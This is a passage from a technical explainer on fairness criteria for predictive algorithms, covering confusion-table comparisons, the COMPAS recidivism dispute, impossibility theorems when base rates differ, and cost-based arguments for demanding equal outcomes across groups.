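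Randomly deleting half of the men who failed would give about the same table. Changing outcomes would not achieve total fairness even in the recorded data. If the designer recorded 250 of the men's failures as successes, the base rates would match, but the predictions would stay the same, so the selection rates would still be 0.53 and 0.50.

Retraining the algorithm on the reweighted data would change its predictions as well. If the algorithm takes sex into account, halving the weight of men's failures halves their estimated odds of failing. A man whose actual risk is 67 percent then gets an estimate of 50 percent. If the algorithm flags anyone with an estimated risk above 50 percent, reweighting has the same effect as raising the cutoff for men to 67 percent while leaving it at 50 percent for women.

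### When the recorded outcomes are themselves biased

Changing outcomes is easier to justify if the records are wrong. Hiring data often record whether an employer chose someone, not whether that person was qualified. If employers discriminated, equalizing the groups' base rates might seem to remove the bias.

In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with data from an audit study, an experiment in which researchers send employers made-up resumes to measure discrimination. For this study, researchers had sent 40,208 resumes to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities, varying the applicants' ages but keeping their skills comparable. Employers called back 19 percent of the younger applicants and 14 percent of the middle-aged and older ones. Without discrimination, the callback rates should have been about equal.

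Sariola and colleagues trained models to predict callbacks and had each model select its top 16 percent of applicants. To equalize the base rates in the training data, they randomly deleted older applicants who had not received a callback. They then compared false positive rates using the recorded callbacks, and again using callbacks corrected for age discrimination.

To correct the callbacks, they estimated how much being younger would raise each applicant's chance of getting one. They then removed callbacks from some younger applicants and gave callbacks to some older ones until the rates were equal.

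| Model trained on resampled data | FPR gap, recorded callbacks | FPR gap, corrected callbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | −3.1 points | +4.2 points |
| Neural network | Broadly similar to the random forest | +9.5 points |

A positive gap means the model wrongly selected younger applicants more often. The "about 10%" disparity that Sariola and colleagues report comes from the neural network's gap. The random forest seemed to favor older applicants slightly on the recorded callbacks, but it favored younger applicants on the corrected ones.

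The gap can change this much because correcting an outcome can turn a correct selection into a false positive. In an example from the paper, a model wrongly selects 30 of 100 younger applicants who are actual negatives and 20 of 100 such older applicants. Suppose 20 more younger applicants got callbacks only because of their age, and the model selected 15 of them. Correcting their outcomes gives the younger group 45 false positives among 120 actual negatives, an FPR of 37.5 percent. The opposite correction for older applicants leaves 5 false positives among 80 actual negatives, or about 6 percent. The gap grows from 10 to 31 points without any change in the model's selections.

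Resampling evens out how many callbacks each group has in the training data, but it doesn't change which applicants got them. When Sariola and colleagues corrected the training data too, the random forest's gap fell to 1.7 points. This also lowered its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen positive above a randomly chosen negative, by about 1 percentage point.

The sizes of these gaps are uncertain. The models were weak, with an AUC of about 0.58 or 0.59 before correction, where random guessing gives 0.5. The corrected callbacks are estimates, because nobody knows which applicants an unbiased employer would have chosen. The correction procedure is meant to change the outcomes that discrimination most likely affected, but the printed steps give callbacks to the older applicants who would have gained least from being younger. Even so, the warning against judging a model by biased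 outcomes holds.

### Training on white defendants only

Berk later tried a different approach, which aims to treat Black defendants the way white defendants are treated. In *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment*, Berk and Elzarka (2019) trained an algorithm only on white defendants and applied it to everyone. They used data on 300,000 people arraigned in a large metropolitan area and predicted whether each would have no arrest, a nonviolent arrest or a violent arrest after release.

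This equalizes the rule that turns a person's record into a prediction but not the records themselves, so the predictions can still differ by race. They wanted a tool that enough stakeholders could accept, even if it was not perfectly fair. They argue that white defendants lose nothing, because the predictions for white defendants are the same as if there were no Black defendants.

The table gives results calculated from their published counts. Here D compares all nine combinations of actual and predicted outcome.

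| Version | Predicted violent, white and Black | Violent arrests missed, white and Black | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on white defendants | 9.5% and 15.7% | 77% and 72% | 0.09 |
| Also using the square root of Black defendants' prior arrests | 9.5% and 20.9% | 77% and 69% | 0.13 |
| Trained on white defendants, with violent arrests given less weight | 2.6% and 5.1% | 91% and 91% | 0.08 |

The actual rates of violent arrest were about 7 percent for white defendants and 11 percent for Black defendants, so D could not have been below about 0.04.

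The second version discounted prior arrests to compensate for heavier policing, but it widened the gap. Berk and Elzarka suspect this happened because the algorithm had been trained on ordinary counts, not their square roots.

They considered the third version more acceptable. Its gap in predicted violence is 2.6 points, compared with 6.1 in the first. But the gap is smaller mostly because the algorithm rarely predicts violence for anyone, and it misses about nine in ten violent arrests. In relative terms, the disparity grew from 1.6 times as many predictions of violence for Black defendants to twice as many.

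Berk and Elzarka also trained an ordinary algorithm on both races, with what they call "remarkably fair initial results". The two confusion tables are nearly identical, with a D of only 0.01, but they don't fit the rest of the paper. Their counts imply violent arrest rates of 10.1 percent for white defendants and 10.4 percent for Black defendants, while the rates in the full data are 7 and 11 percent. The samples are too large for chance to explain the difference, but a mistake in dividing the cases by race could. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the result shouldn't count as an example of near-total fairness.

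The related paper *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* (2020) also uses 300,000 arraignments, and similarly reports a confusion table effectively free of meaningful racial differences. If its base rates were also 7 and 11 percent, this could be true of the recorded outcomes only if a gap of about 4 points doesn't count as meaningful.

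### Matching the groups' records

To deal with the remaining differences in records, Berk, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2021), in *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Optimal Transport*, also used optimal transport, a way to turn one distribution into another with as little total change as possible. They replaced each Black defendant's record with a similar one from the distribution of white defendants' records. In their illustration, an 18-year-old with three robbery arrests and a first arrest at 14 might be assessed as a 20-year-old with one robbery arrest and a first arrest at 16.

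Before transport, the algorithm trained on white defendants predicted violence for 28 percent of white defendants and 41 percent of Black defendants. The actual rates were 7.5 and 11 percent. The predictions were higher because the designers treated a missed violent arrest as eight times as bad as a false alarm. After transport, the distributions of age, prior violent arrests and age at first adult charge looked the same for both races. If the distributions of whole records match too, a single rule selects the same share of each group, so the method is designed to achieve statistical parity.

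The algorithm can't also equalize both predictive values on the recorded outcomes. Suppose it predicts violence for 28 percent of each group, and those predictions are equally reliable for both groups. Among defendants predicted to be nonviolent, about 9.5 percent of Black defendants would then be arrested for violence, compared with 4.6 percent of white defendants.

Berk, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen reply that recorded outcomes are the wrong standard, because an arrest after release depends partly on policing and other conditions that the algorithm doesn't control. They would compare predictions with what would have happened if Black defendants had been treated like similar white defendants after release. Nobody can observe those hypothetical outcomes, and they prove that testing any criterion involving outcomes would require untestable assumptions. On this view, unequal recorded base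 rates don't rule out total fairness judged by the hypothetical outcomes. But nobody could verify that an algorithm had achieved it, so a buyer could not usefully write it into a contract.

Both methods also face practical objections. Transport uses race for each prediction, which invites legal challenges, although Berk, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen argue that US law does not prohibit every use of race. Berk and Elzarka also consider the interests of crime victims. The city they studied had 351 homicides in 2018, and 92 percent of the victims were African American. If an algorithm discounts prior or future violence, the people most at risk from its mistakes may belong to the group it is meant to help.

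### Optimizing several criteria together

A designer can also try to match the tables as closely as possible instead of enforcing one criterion at a time. Suppose the designer sorts each group into bins by score and chooses the chance of a positive prediction in each bin. Each cell proportion is then a weighted sum of those chances, so a linear program like the one for equalized odds can find the most accurate algorithm with D below a chosen limit. Limiting D also avoids separate constraints on PPV and NPV, which are harder to handle because their denominators change with the predictions.

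Another approach is to train a second model as an adversary. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* describes a 2018 method by Zhang and colleagues, in which the adversary is trained to predict a person's group from the main model's prediction, and the main model is penalized when the adversary succeeds. If the adversary were also given the actual outcome and still did no better than guessing from the groups' sizes, the main model would be totally fair. When base rates differ, however, the outcome alone gives the adversary some information about the group, and no change to the main model's predictions can remove it.

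Neither approach can bring D below the base-rate gap, but more than one algorithm can reach that minimum. In this example, group A has a base rate of 0.40 and group B a base rate of 0.50:

| | A | B with equalized odds | B with equal selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| TP, FN, FP, TN | 0.32, 0.08, 0.12, 0.48 | 0.40, 0.10, 0.10, 0.40 | 0.37, 0.13, 0.07, 0.43 |
| Selection rate | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
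| TPR | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| FPR | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| PPV | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| NPV | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| FN / FP | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.86 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| D from group A | | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Both versions for group B are as close to group A's table as the base rates allow, and both match group A's accuracy. The first also matches group A's error rates, but its selection rate is 6 points higher. The second matches the selection rate, but TPR and FPR differ by 6 points each, and the gaps in PPV, NPV and the error ratio all grow. Optimization alone can't determine which version is fairer, so the designer has to specify which gaps matter most.

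## Choosing which criteria to keep when base rates differ

When base rates differ, total fairness cannot be achieved, so someone has to decide which criteria to keep. The best-known argument about that choice began in 2016 and concerned COMPAS, a commercial risk score that Broward County, Florida, used in deciding which defendants to release before trial.

### Two readings of the COMPAS data

COMPAS scores each defendant from 1 to 10. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained the scores from 2013 and 2014 and checked which defendants reoffended, defined as a new arrest within two years. They counted any score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. The first row of the table gives their published counts, and the rest is calculated from those counts.

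| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| TP, FN, FP, TN (people) | 1,369, 532, 805, 990 | 505, 461, 349, 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Selection rate | 59% | 35% |
| TPR | 72% | 52% |
| FPR | 45% | 23% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |
| NPV | 65% | 71% |
| FN / FP | 0.66 | 1.32 |
| Accuracy | 64% | 67% |

The reporters based their charge of racial bias on the error rates. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants. Northpointe, the developer, replied that its predictions were about equally reliable for both races. The company rejected the charge outright in *Response to ProPublica*, published under its later name, equivant. Three outside researchers, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, also rejected it in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*.

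Both sides described the data correctly, and Grazioso and colleagues point out that both claims can be true when base rates differ. The developer's defense is strongest for PPV, but conditional use accuracy equality also requires equal NPV. NPV differs by 6 points, because 35 percent of the Black defendants with a low score reoffended, compared with 29 percent of the white defendants. At about this level of reliability, matching both predictive values exactly would have required the two groups' selection rates to differ by about 40 points instead of 24.

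These counts include the error Barenstein found, which inflated the number of reoffenders. If correcting it lowers the odds of reoffending by the same factor for both races, the PPVs fall to about 54 and 50 percent. The gap is still about 4 points and the error rates don't change, so the correction doesn't resolve the dispute.

### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained the conflict with one equation. PPV determines how many false positives there are for each true positive:

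FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV

Since TP is p × TPR and FP is (1 − p) × FPR, this becomes

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

For COMPAS, the three factors on the right are

- Black defendants: 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.448
- White defendants: 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.235

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, the first factor in the equation makes their FPRs differ, so equal PPV is incompatible with equalized odds. The exception is an algorithm with no false positives (or no true positives), because then both sides of the equation are zero. For example, an imperfect algorithm that identifies 60 percent of actual positives in each group and produces no false positives has equal PPV, TPR and FPR across groups at any base rates.

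Chouldechova calls the COMPAS error gaps a direct consequence of equal PPV at unequal base rates. This explains why there is a gap, but not why it is this large. The FPR for Black defendants is 1.91 times the FPR for white defendants, and this ratio is the product of three factors. The difference in base rates contributes a factor of 1.63, which was beyond the developer's control. The other two factors were not beyond its control. They are 1.38 from the difference in TPR and 0.85 from the slightly higher PPV for Black defendants.

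The identity also doesn't determine which error rate has to differ. If PPV were 63 percent and TPR 72 percent for both races, the FPR would be 45 percent for Black defendants and 27 percent for white defendants. If PPV stayed the same but the FPR were instead 23 percent for both, the algorithm would flag 38 percent of Black reoffenders and 61 percent of white ones. COMPAS may not predict well enough to achieve either result.

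Chouldechova found that large differences in error rates remained at a higher cutoff than ProPublica's, which some critics had thought too low. She also showed how these differences could affect sentences. If a judge gives the maximum penalty to everyone labeled high-risk and the minimum to everyone else, the difference between two groups' average penalties is the difference in how often they get the label, multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum. If the label adds a year in prison, then among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants serve about 2.6 months longer on average than white defendants.

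### The same conflict for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that estimate a probability. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: among people in either group with a score of 0.7, for example, 70 percent are actual positives.
- Balance for the positive class: actual positives have the same average score in both groups.
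- Balance for the negative class: so do actual negatives.

All three can hold only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. The proof is short. Let y be the average score of actual positives and x the average score of actual negatives, which the balance conditions make the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal its base rate, so p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, or

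x = p / (1 − p) × (1 − y)

If base rates differ between the groups, all three conditions can hold only when every actual positive has a score of 1 and every actual negative has a score of 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that as the permitted violations of the conditions shrink toward zero, the data must approach either equal base rates or perfect prediction. These results apply to any way of assigning scores, including human judgment, so replacing COMPAS with a judge's own estimates of risk would not avoid the conflict.

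Calibration and equal PPV are easy to confuse, but a developer who demonstrates one has not demonstrated the other. Suppose everyone above the cutoff scores either 0.6 or 0.9, and both scores are calibrated in both groups. If 80 percent of flagged people in one group score 0.6, its PPV is 0.66. If 80 percent in the other group score 0.9, its PPV is 0.84. Chouldechova found that COMPAS was approximately calibrated and also had roughly equal PPVs at cutoffs of 4 or higher.

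Researchers on educational testing had reached much the same point in the 1970s. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace the debate back to Anne Cleary, who called a test biased if its predictions were consistently too high or too low for some group. In 1971 Thorndike proposed instead that the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed should be the same in every group. Darlington proved that year that the two ideas conflict unless the test predicts perfectly or the outcome is unrelated to group. These are essentially the two exceptions that Kleinberg and colleagues found 45 years later. By 1976, researchers had also described equal TPR, equal PPV, equalized odds and conditional use accuracy equality. They never agreed on which to use, and work on such definitions largely stopped.

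Thorndike's ratio should be used more often, because a defendant can understand the disparity it shows without knowing what a false positive rate is. It is the number of people flagged divided by the number who reoffend, or q / p, which also equals TPR / PPV. On ProPublica's counts, COMPAS flagged 114 Black defendants for every 100 who reoffended, and 88 white defendants for every 100 who reoffended. Correcting the inflated counts would raise both figures by a similar proportion.

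### What matching the error rates would cost

Someone who sides with ProPublica can equalize COMPAS's error rates with Hardt and colleagues' randomizing method. One solution changes a random 15 percent of Black defendants' high-risk labels to low risk (about 316 people in these data) and a random 19 percent of white defendants' low-risk labels to high risk (about 311 people).

| | Black, original | White, original | Black, adjusted | White, adjusted |
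|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 59% | 35% | 50% | 47% |
| TPR | 72% | 52% | 62% | 62% |
| FPR | 45% | 23% | 38% | 38% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% | 63% | 51% |
| NPV | 65% | 71% | 60% | 71% |
| FN / FP | 0.66 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy | 64% | 67% | 62% | 62% |

The gap in selection rates almost disappears as well. But a high-risk label now means a 63 percent chance of reoffending for a Black defendant and 51 percent for a white one, so a judge who knows this has a reason to treat the same label differently by race. Accuracy also falls for both groups.

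Issues in Science and Technology's *What is "Fair"?* quotes a Stanford team's objection that such adjustments violate equal treatment by giving white defendants higher scores than equally risky Black defendants. The objection is especially strong here because the adjustment raises people's labels at random. Applying a different cutoff to each race's actual scores would avoid some of the randomness but would still treat defendants with equal scores differently. However, leaving COMPAS unchanged means accepting that it labels Black defendants who do not reoffend high-risk more often than white defendants who do not reoffend.

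### What each pair of notions forces

The COMPAS dispute was over whether to equalize error rates or predictive values. Matsui Smola and Smola add selection rates and consider every pair of criteria. The earlier proofs showed that when base rates differ, equalized odds is compatible with statistical parity only if the algorithm is uninformative, and with conditional use accuracy equality only if the score determines the outcome exactly. Statistical parity and conditional use accuracy equality can't both hold in that case. So a useful, imperfect algorithm can fully satisfy at most one of the three.

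Matsui Smola and Smola also quantify the conflict between statistical parity and equalized odds when the two hold only approximately. For yes-or-no predictions, TPR minus FPR in either group cannot exceed

(gap in selection rates + larger of the gaps in TPR and FPR) / gap in base rates

The adjusted COMPAS predictions exactly meet this limit. TPR minus FPR is 0.23 and the base rates are 12 points apart, so the gap in selection rates is 0.23 × 12, or about 2.8 points. The original predictions are far from the limit. Their TPR minus FPR is up to 0.29, which requires the two gaps in the numerator to add up to at least 3.5 points, but they add up to 45. The conflict between statistical parity and equalized odds therefore explains very little of the disparity in COMPAS. Most of the harm from removing that disparity would be to predictive values, which this limit doesn't cover.

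A designer who has matched the error rates across groups can shrink the remaining gap in selection rates by giving a random share of people in both groups the same fixed answer. If TPR is 0.8, FPR is 0.2 and base rates differ by 10 points, selection rates differ by 6 points. Giving half of each group the fixed answer cuts that gap to 3 points and TPR minus FPR from 0.6 to 0.3. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that no other method can do better as long as error rates stay matched.

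An experiment on Adult, COMPAS and California income data, with ten random splits of each, measured how much matching error rates across groups reduces performance. In all 30 cases, only the group that was easier to predict lost performance. For the harder-to-predict group, the matched rule's true positive rate minus false positive rate was as high as any cutoff on that group's scores could give.

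Their approximate result for equalized odds and conditional use accuracy equality is much weaker. If a calibrated score satisfies the m most informative of the criteria that make up equalized odds for scores, its average distance from the actual outcome (0 or 1) is at most 1 / (√(m + 1) × the gap in base rates). With a gap of 10 points, this limit is 1 or more until m reaches 100. The distance can never exceed 1, so the result has no practical use for a short list of criteria. Statistical parity and conditional use accuracy equality can both nearly hold only within the tolerance that the base rates allow.

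### Why a longer checklist doesn't settle it

An auditor might hope to avoid choosing by checking more and more criteria. But by Matsui Smola and Smola's theorem, no finite checklist can certify that two groups' data are the same, except in simple cases such as the confusion table. Here is a small example with two criteria, equal average scores and equal shares of people scoring above 0.5:

| Score | Group a | Group b |
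|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25% | 15% |
| 0.3 | 25% | 35% |
| 0.7 | 25% | 35% |
| 0.9 | 25% | 15% |

Both groups average 0.5, and half of each scores above 0.5. But if the cutoff rises to 0.8, the algorithm selects 25 percent of group a and 15 percent of group b.

The same construction works for any finite list of criteria. Each criterion sets one equation for the differences between the groups' shares at each score value, and the requirement that each group's shares add up to 100 percent sets another. If there are at least two more score values than criteria, there are more unknowns than equations, so the groups can always differ in some way that still meets every criterion on the list.

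The theorem guarantees that some other criterion fails, but it doesn't show that the failure matters. For example, a bank that will only ever use one cutoff can ignore a disparity at a different cutoff. Matsui Smola and Smola conclude that designers should choose criteria deliberately, with the people affected in mind. They suggest that error rates may matter most in criminal justice and selection rates in hiring.

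### Keeping three criteria out of seven

Equalized odds and conditional use accuracy equality each require two equations, so a designer can keep half of one and half of the other. Defrance and De Bie split them up, which leaves seven criteria with one equation each: equal selection rate, TPR, FPR, PPV, NPV, accuracy and FN / FP. They then asked which combinations can be met when base rates differ.

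Under their definition, a combination of criteria is "possible" only if, over a whole range of pairs of base rates, every cell in both tables can still take a range of values. This excludes combinations that rely on equal base rates. Perfect prediction meets five of the seven criteria at any base rates, but it doesn't count because it fixes false positives and false negatives at zero. A fair coin toss meets four (selection rate, TPR, FPR and accuracy), but it doesn't count either because it fixes every cell once the base rates are known.

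On this definition, all 21 pairs of criteria can be met together, but only five of the 35 triples can, and no set of four can. Four criteria can be met together only if every triple among them can, and no set of four has all its triples among those five.

**Selection rate, TPR and FPR.** As shown earlier, all three can be equal across groups only if the classifier is uninformative. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, reach the same result and give an example of a bank screening mortgage applicants. A third of the experienced workers repay on time, compared with a tenth of the young workers. The bank's algorithm selects 30 percent of each group, and also 30 percent of those who repay and 30 percent of those who don't, so it is no better than a random draw at identifying who will repay.

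If the bank instead had a TPR of 80 percent and an FPR of 20 percent for both groups, it would select 40 percent of the experienced workers and 26 percent of the young ones. The ratio is 0.65, which fails the four-fifths rule. Bargh and colleagues note that many legal and professional frameworks rely on statistical parity because it doesn't require outcome data. They recommend examining base rates before enforcing statistical parity, but examining base rates requires outcome data.

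**TPR, FPR and accuracy** can all be equal across groups with different base rates only if TPR equals the true negative rate, as it does in the parole algorithm. The adjusted COMPAS predictions come very close to meeting this condition.

Defrance and De Bie explored the combination of PPV, NPV and accuracy numerically, but it has a simpler description. If base rates differ between groups while PPV and NPV match, selection rates must differ, so accuracy can match only if PPV equals NPV. If both are 90 percent, all three criteria can be met for any base rates between 10 and 90 percent.

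**TPR, PPV and FN / FP.** This triple needs no such coincidence, because any two of its criteria generally imply the third. Suppose the base rates are 30 and 20 percent:

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| TP, FN, FP, TN | 0.18, 0.12, 0.09, 0.61 | 0.12, 0.08, 0.06, 0.74 |
| TPR | 60% | 60% |
| PPV | 67% | 67% |
| FN / FP | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Selection rate | 27% | 18% |
| FPR | 12.9% | 7.5% |
| NPV | 84% | 90% |
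| Accuracy | 79% | 86% |

The first three cells in group a are all 1.5 times those in group b, and so is the base rate. The true negatives don't scale the same way, because they make up the rest of each table. Thorndike's ratio depends only on TPR and PPV, so it is 0.9 in both groups. In hiring, qualified applicants from both groups have the same chance of a job, and new hires from both are equally likely to be qualified. Who loses out depends on what a positive prediction means. In parole, where it may keep someone in prison, an algorithm can satisfy this triple and still wrongly flag 12.9 percent of group a's actual negatives but only 7.5 percent of group b's.

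**FPR, NPV and FN / FP.** This is the same triple with positives and negatives swapped, and it suits parole better. In both groups, people who would succeed on parole face the same risk of a false alarm, and a prediction of success is equally reliable. Defrance and De Bie suggest that one of these two triples may be appropriate when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other.

Looking only for the largest set of compatible criteria can miss good smaller sets. Equal selection rates and equal TPR work well as a pair, but Defrance and De Bie's list of maximal sets includes them only as part of the first triple, where adding equal FPR makes the combination useless. Bell and colleagues describe a school that might want this pair. The school offers tutoring to students at risk of failing ninth grade. It wants to offer it to the same share of privileged and underprivileged students, without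 missing a larger share of the students who need help in one group than in the other.

The table compares the main options for two groups with base rates of 30 and 20 percent, listing the group with the higher rate first. Which option is best depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

| Kept equal | What it gives | What it gives up in an example |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate and TPR | Equal access to places, and an equal chance for actual positives | With selection at 27% and TPR at 60%, PPV is 67% and 44%, and FPR is 13% and 19% |
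| Selection rate and PPV | Equal access to places, and equally reliable positive predictions | With selection at 20% and PPV at 75%, TPR is 50% and 75% |
| FPR and PPV | Equal risk of a false alarm, and equally reliable positive predictions | With FPR at 10% and PPV at 60%, TPR is 35% and 60% |
| TPR and FPR (also accuracy, if TPR equals the true negative rate) | Equal error rates | With TPR at 80% and FPR at 20%, PPV is 63% and 50%, and selection is 38% and 32% |
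| PPV and NPV (also accuracy, if PPV equals NPV) | Predictions that mean the same in both groups | With both at 90%, selection is 25% and 12.5%, and TPR is 75% and 56% |
| TPR, PPV and FN / FP | An equal chance for actual positives, and equally reliable positive predictions | With TPR at 60% and PPV at 67%, FPR is 12.9% and 7.5%, and selection is 27% and 18% |
| FPR, NPV and FN / FP | Equal risk of a false alarm, and equally reliable negative predictions | With FPR at 10% and NPV at 90%, TPR is 77% and 60%, and selection is 30% and 20% |
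| Selection rate, TPR and FPR | Equal selection and equal error rates | All information about the outcome |

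## Deciding from the costs whether to demand it

Makhlouf and colleagues give the only published advice on when to use total fairness. In one sentence, they suggest considering it when any difference between groups in misclassification or acceptance rates is very costly. They add in a footnote that the cost can be financial, ethical or reputational. In their summary table, they recommend total fairness when actual outcomes are known and both kinds of error matter. They warn against it when the records are unreliable, when discrimination may affect intersecting groups, or when the cutoff is likely to change.

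The relevant cost is the cost of a difference between groups, which is easy to confuse with the cost of an error. Locking up someone who would not have committed a crime is a costly error, but that is a reason to make fewer such errors in every group. A difference is costly when the gap itself does harm. A bank that wrongly rejects good borrowers from one group more often than from another may face a lawsuit or lose that group's trust, even if it makes few mistakes overall.

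The advice doesn't explain why someone in that position should demand all five criteria instead of one or two, but putting a cost on each cell of the confusion table gives a reason.

### Equal burdens whatever the costs

Let c_TP be the cost of each true positive, and so on for the other cells. A benefit counts as a negative cost. A group's average cost per person is then

c_TP × TP + c_FN × FN + c_FP × FP + c_TN × TN

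Two groups meet total fairness exactly when their average costs match whatever the four costs are. If the groups meet total fairness, their cell proportions match, so their average costs match too. Conversely, if their average costs match for every possible set of costs, they match when a false positive has a cost of 1 and the other outcomes have a cost of 0. Each group's average cost is then its FP, so FP must match. The same argument shows that each of the other cells must match.

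Total fairness therefore suits cases where people disagree about the costs but agree that groups should bear equal burdens. Three opinions can be enough to require it. Suppose one member of a parole board cares only about missed failures (FN), another only about false alarms (FP), and a third only about the expense of supervising everyone flagged (TP + FP). Satisfying all three requires FN, FP and TP to match across groups, and then TN must match as well.

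Makhlouf and colleagues judge errors in child protection decisions in two ways. In one passage, they want predictions of maltreatment to be reliable because a positive one may put a child in foster care, at a high cost. In another, they call a false positive less damaging than a false negative because it leads only to a useless intervention. They also point out that lenders and borrowers rank the two errors in a loan decision differently.

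If the tables match only approximately, the groups' average costs differ by at most the distance D between the tables times the difference between the highest and lowest of the four costs. If D is 0.01 and the costs range from $0 to $20,000, the averages differ by at most $200 per person.

### When people agree on the costs

If everyone accepts the same four costs, equal burdens require only one equation. Suppose correct decisions cost nothing and a false positive costs 1:

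| Cost of a false negative | Group a (FN 0.04, FP 0.20) | Group b (FN 0.06, FP 0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Groups a and b bear equal burdens when a false negative costs five times as much as a false positive. Group a is worse off when the two errors cost the same, and group b is worse off when a false negative costs ten times as much.

Overall accuracy equality is the right criterion when false positives and false negatives are equally serious. Makhlouf and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an illness where treating a healthy patient causes about the same complications as leaving a sick one untreated. When one error is more serious than the other, Berk and colleagues recommend weighting each by its seriousness.

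Makhlouf and colleagues also suggest treatment equality when one error costs a fixed fraction of the other, for example a third in lending. But treatment equality only equalizes the ratio between the two kinds of error, so one group can still have many more errors than another. In their hiring example, the ratios are equal, but the algorithm makes six mistakes about eight women and three about eight men, so the women's average cost is twice the men's whatever the relative cost of the two errors.

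### When only errors are costly

Suppose people disagree about how bad each error is but agree that correct decisions cost nothing. Equal burdens then require only FN and FP to match, which overall accuracy equality and treatment equality together ensure. Unlike total fairness, this is possible with different base rates:

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| TP, FN, FP, TN | 0.25, 0.05, 0.10, 0.60 | 0.15, 0.05, 0.10, 0.70 |
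| Base rate | 30% | 20% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| FN / FP | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Selection rate | 35% | 25% |
| TPR | 83% | 75% |
| PPV | 71% | 60% |

Requiring equal selection rates on top of equal errors means requiring total fairness again, so someone who wants both is also asking for equal base rates, perhaps without realizing it.

### Reading costs from the error ratio

Berk and colleagues interpret the ratio of false negatives to false positives as a cost ratio, which amounts to choosing the cost of each error so that the total cost of false negatives equals the total cost of false positives.

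The interpretation makes sense if a parole board chooses the ratio and someone tunes the algorithm to produce it. It is less reliable as evidence of what costs an algorithm actually used. When both errors cost the same, the cheapest policy is to flag everyone whose risk is above 50 percent. Here is that policy applied to two groups, with accurate estimates of risk:

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
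| Risk in the half below the cutoff | 40% | 20% |
| Risk in the half above the cutoff | 80% | 60% |
| FN | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| FP | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| FN / FP | 2 | 0.5 |

The policy gave false positives and false negatives equal weight in both groups, and the ratio of the two errors differs between the groups only because their risks differ. Yet under Berk's interpretation, a false positive costs twice as much as a false negative in group a and half as much in group b. An auditor who finds a violation of treatment equality should therefore ask how the designers set the cutoffs before accusing them of valuing one group's errors differently.

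If a designer weights false negatives more heavily for men, for example to equalize error rates, releasing a man who fails on parole counts as a bigger mistake than releasing a woman who also fails.

Sometimes the same outcome does more harm in one group than in the other. A few days of wrongful detention, for example, may harm someone in an insecure job far more than someone with savings. If a false positive does twice as much harm in group b as in group a, group b suffers twice as much from false positives when the groups' tables are identical. Halving group b's false positives would fix that, but those people would move to other cells of the table, and the total harm from those cells could then differ between the groups. Unless neither group has any false positives, no single pair of tables balances the burdens for every set of harms in which a false positive is twice as bad for group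 b. Total fairness is a sensible demand only if each outcome does about the same harm in both groups.

### Face recognition at an identity check

Many online services compare an applicant's face with the photo on an identity document. Here a positive is a match, so a false negative rejects a genuine applicant and a false positive accepts an impostor. The base rate is the share of applicants who are who they claim to be, which is presumably close to 100 percent in every group.

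The costs of false rejections and false matches are hard to compare. A wrongly rejected applicant may only need to try again, or may lose access to a benefit. A false match mainly harms the person whose identity the impostor is using, who is often similar to the impostor in age, sex and ethnicity. Because the costs are disputed and the base rates are nearly equal, identity verification is a better candidate for total fairness than most applications.

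The closest thing to an official rule is in the *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that sets standards and tests face recognition algorithms. The guidelines allow at most one false match per 10,000 comparisons of different people, and at most one false rejection per 100 comparisons of the same person. Neither rate may be more than 25 percent higher for any demographic group than for the overall population. For example, if 0.6 percent of genuine applicants are rejected overall, the limit for any group is 0.75 percent.

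The table shows how close this comes to total fairness. It compares the overall population with two hypothetical groups, assuming that 1 percent of all applicants are impostors.

| | Overall population | Group at both limits | Group with twice as many impostors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impostors among applicants | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| False rejection rate | 0.60% | 0.75% | 0.60% |
| False match rate | 0.0100% | 0.0125% | 0.0100% |
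| Applicants accepted | 98.4% | 98.3% | 97.4% |
| Rejected applicants who are impostors (NPV) | 63% | 57% | 77% |
| D from the overall population | | 0.0015 | 0.010 |

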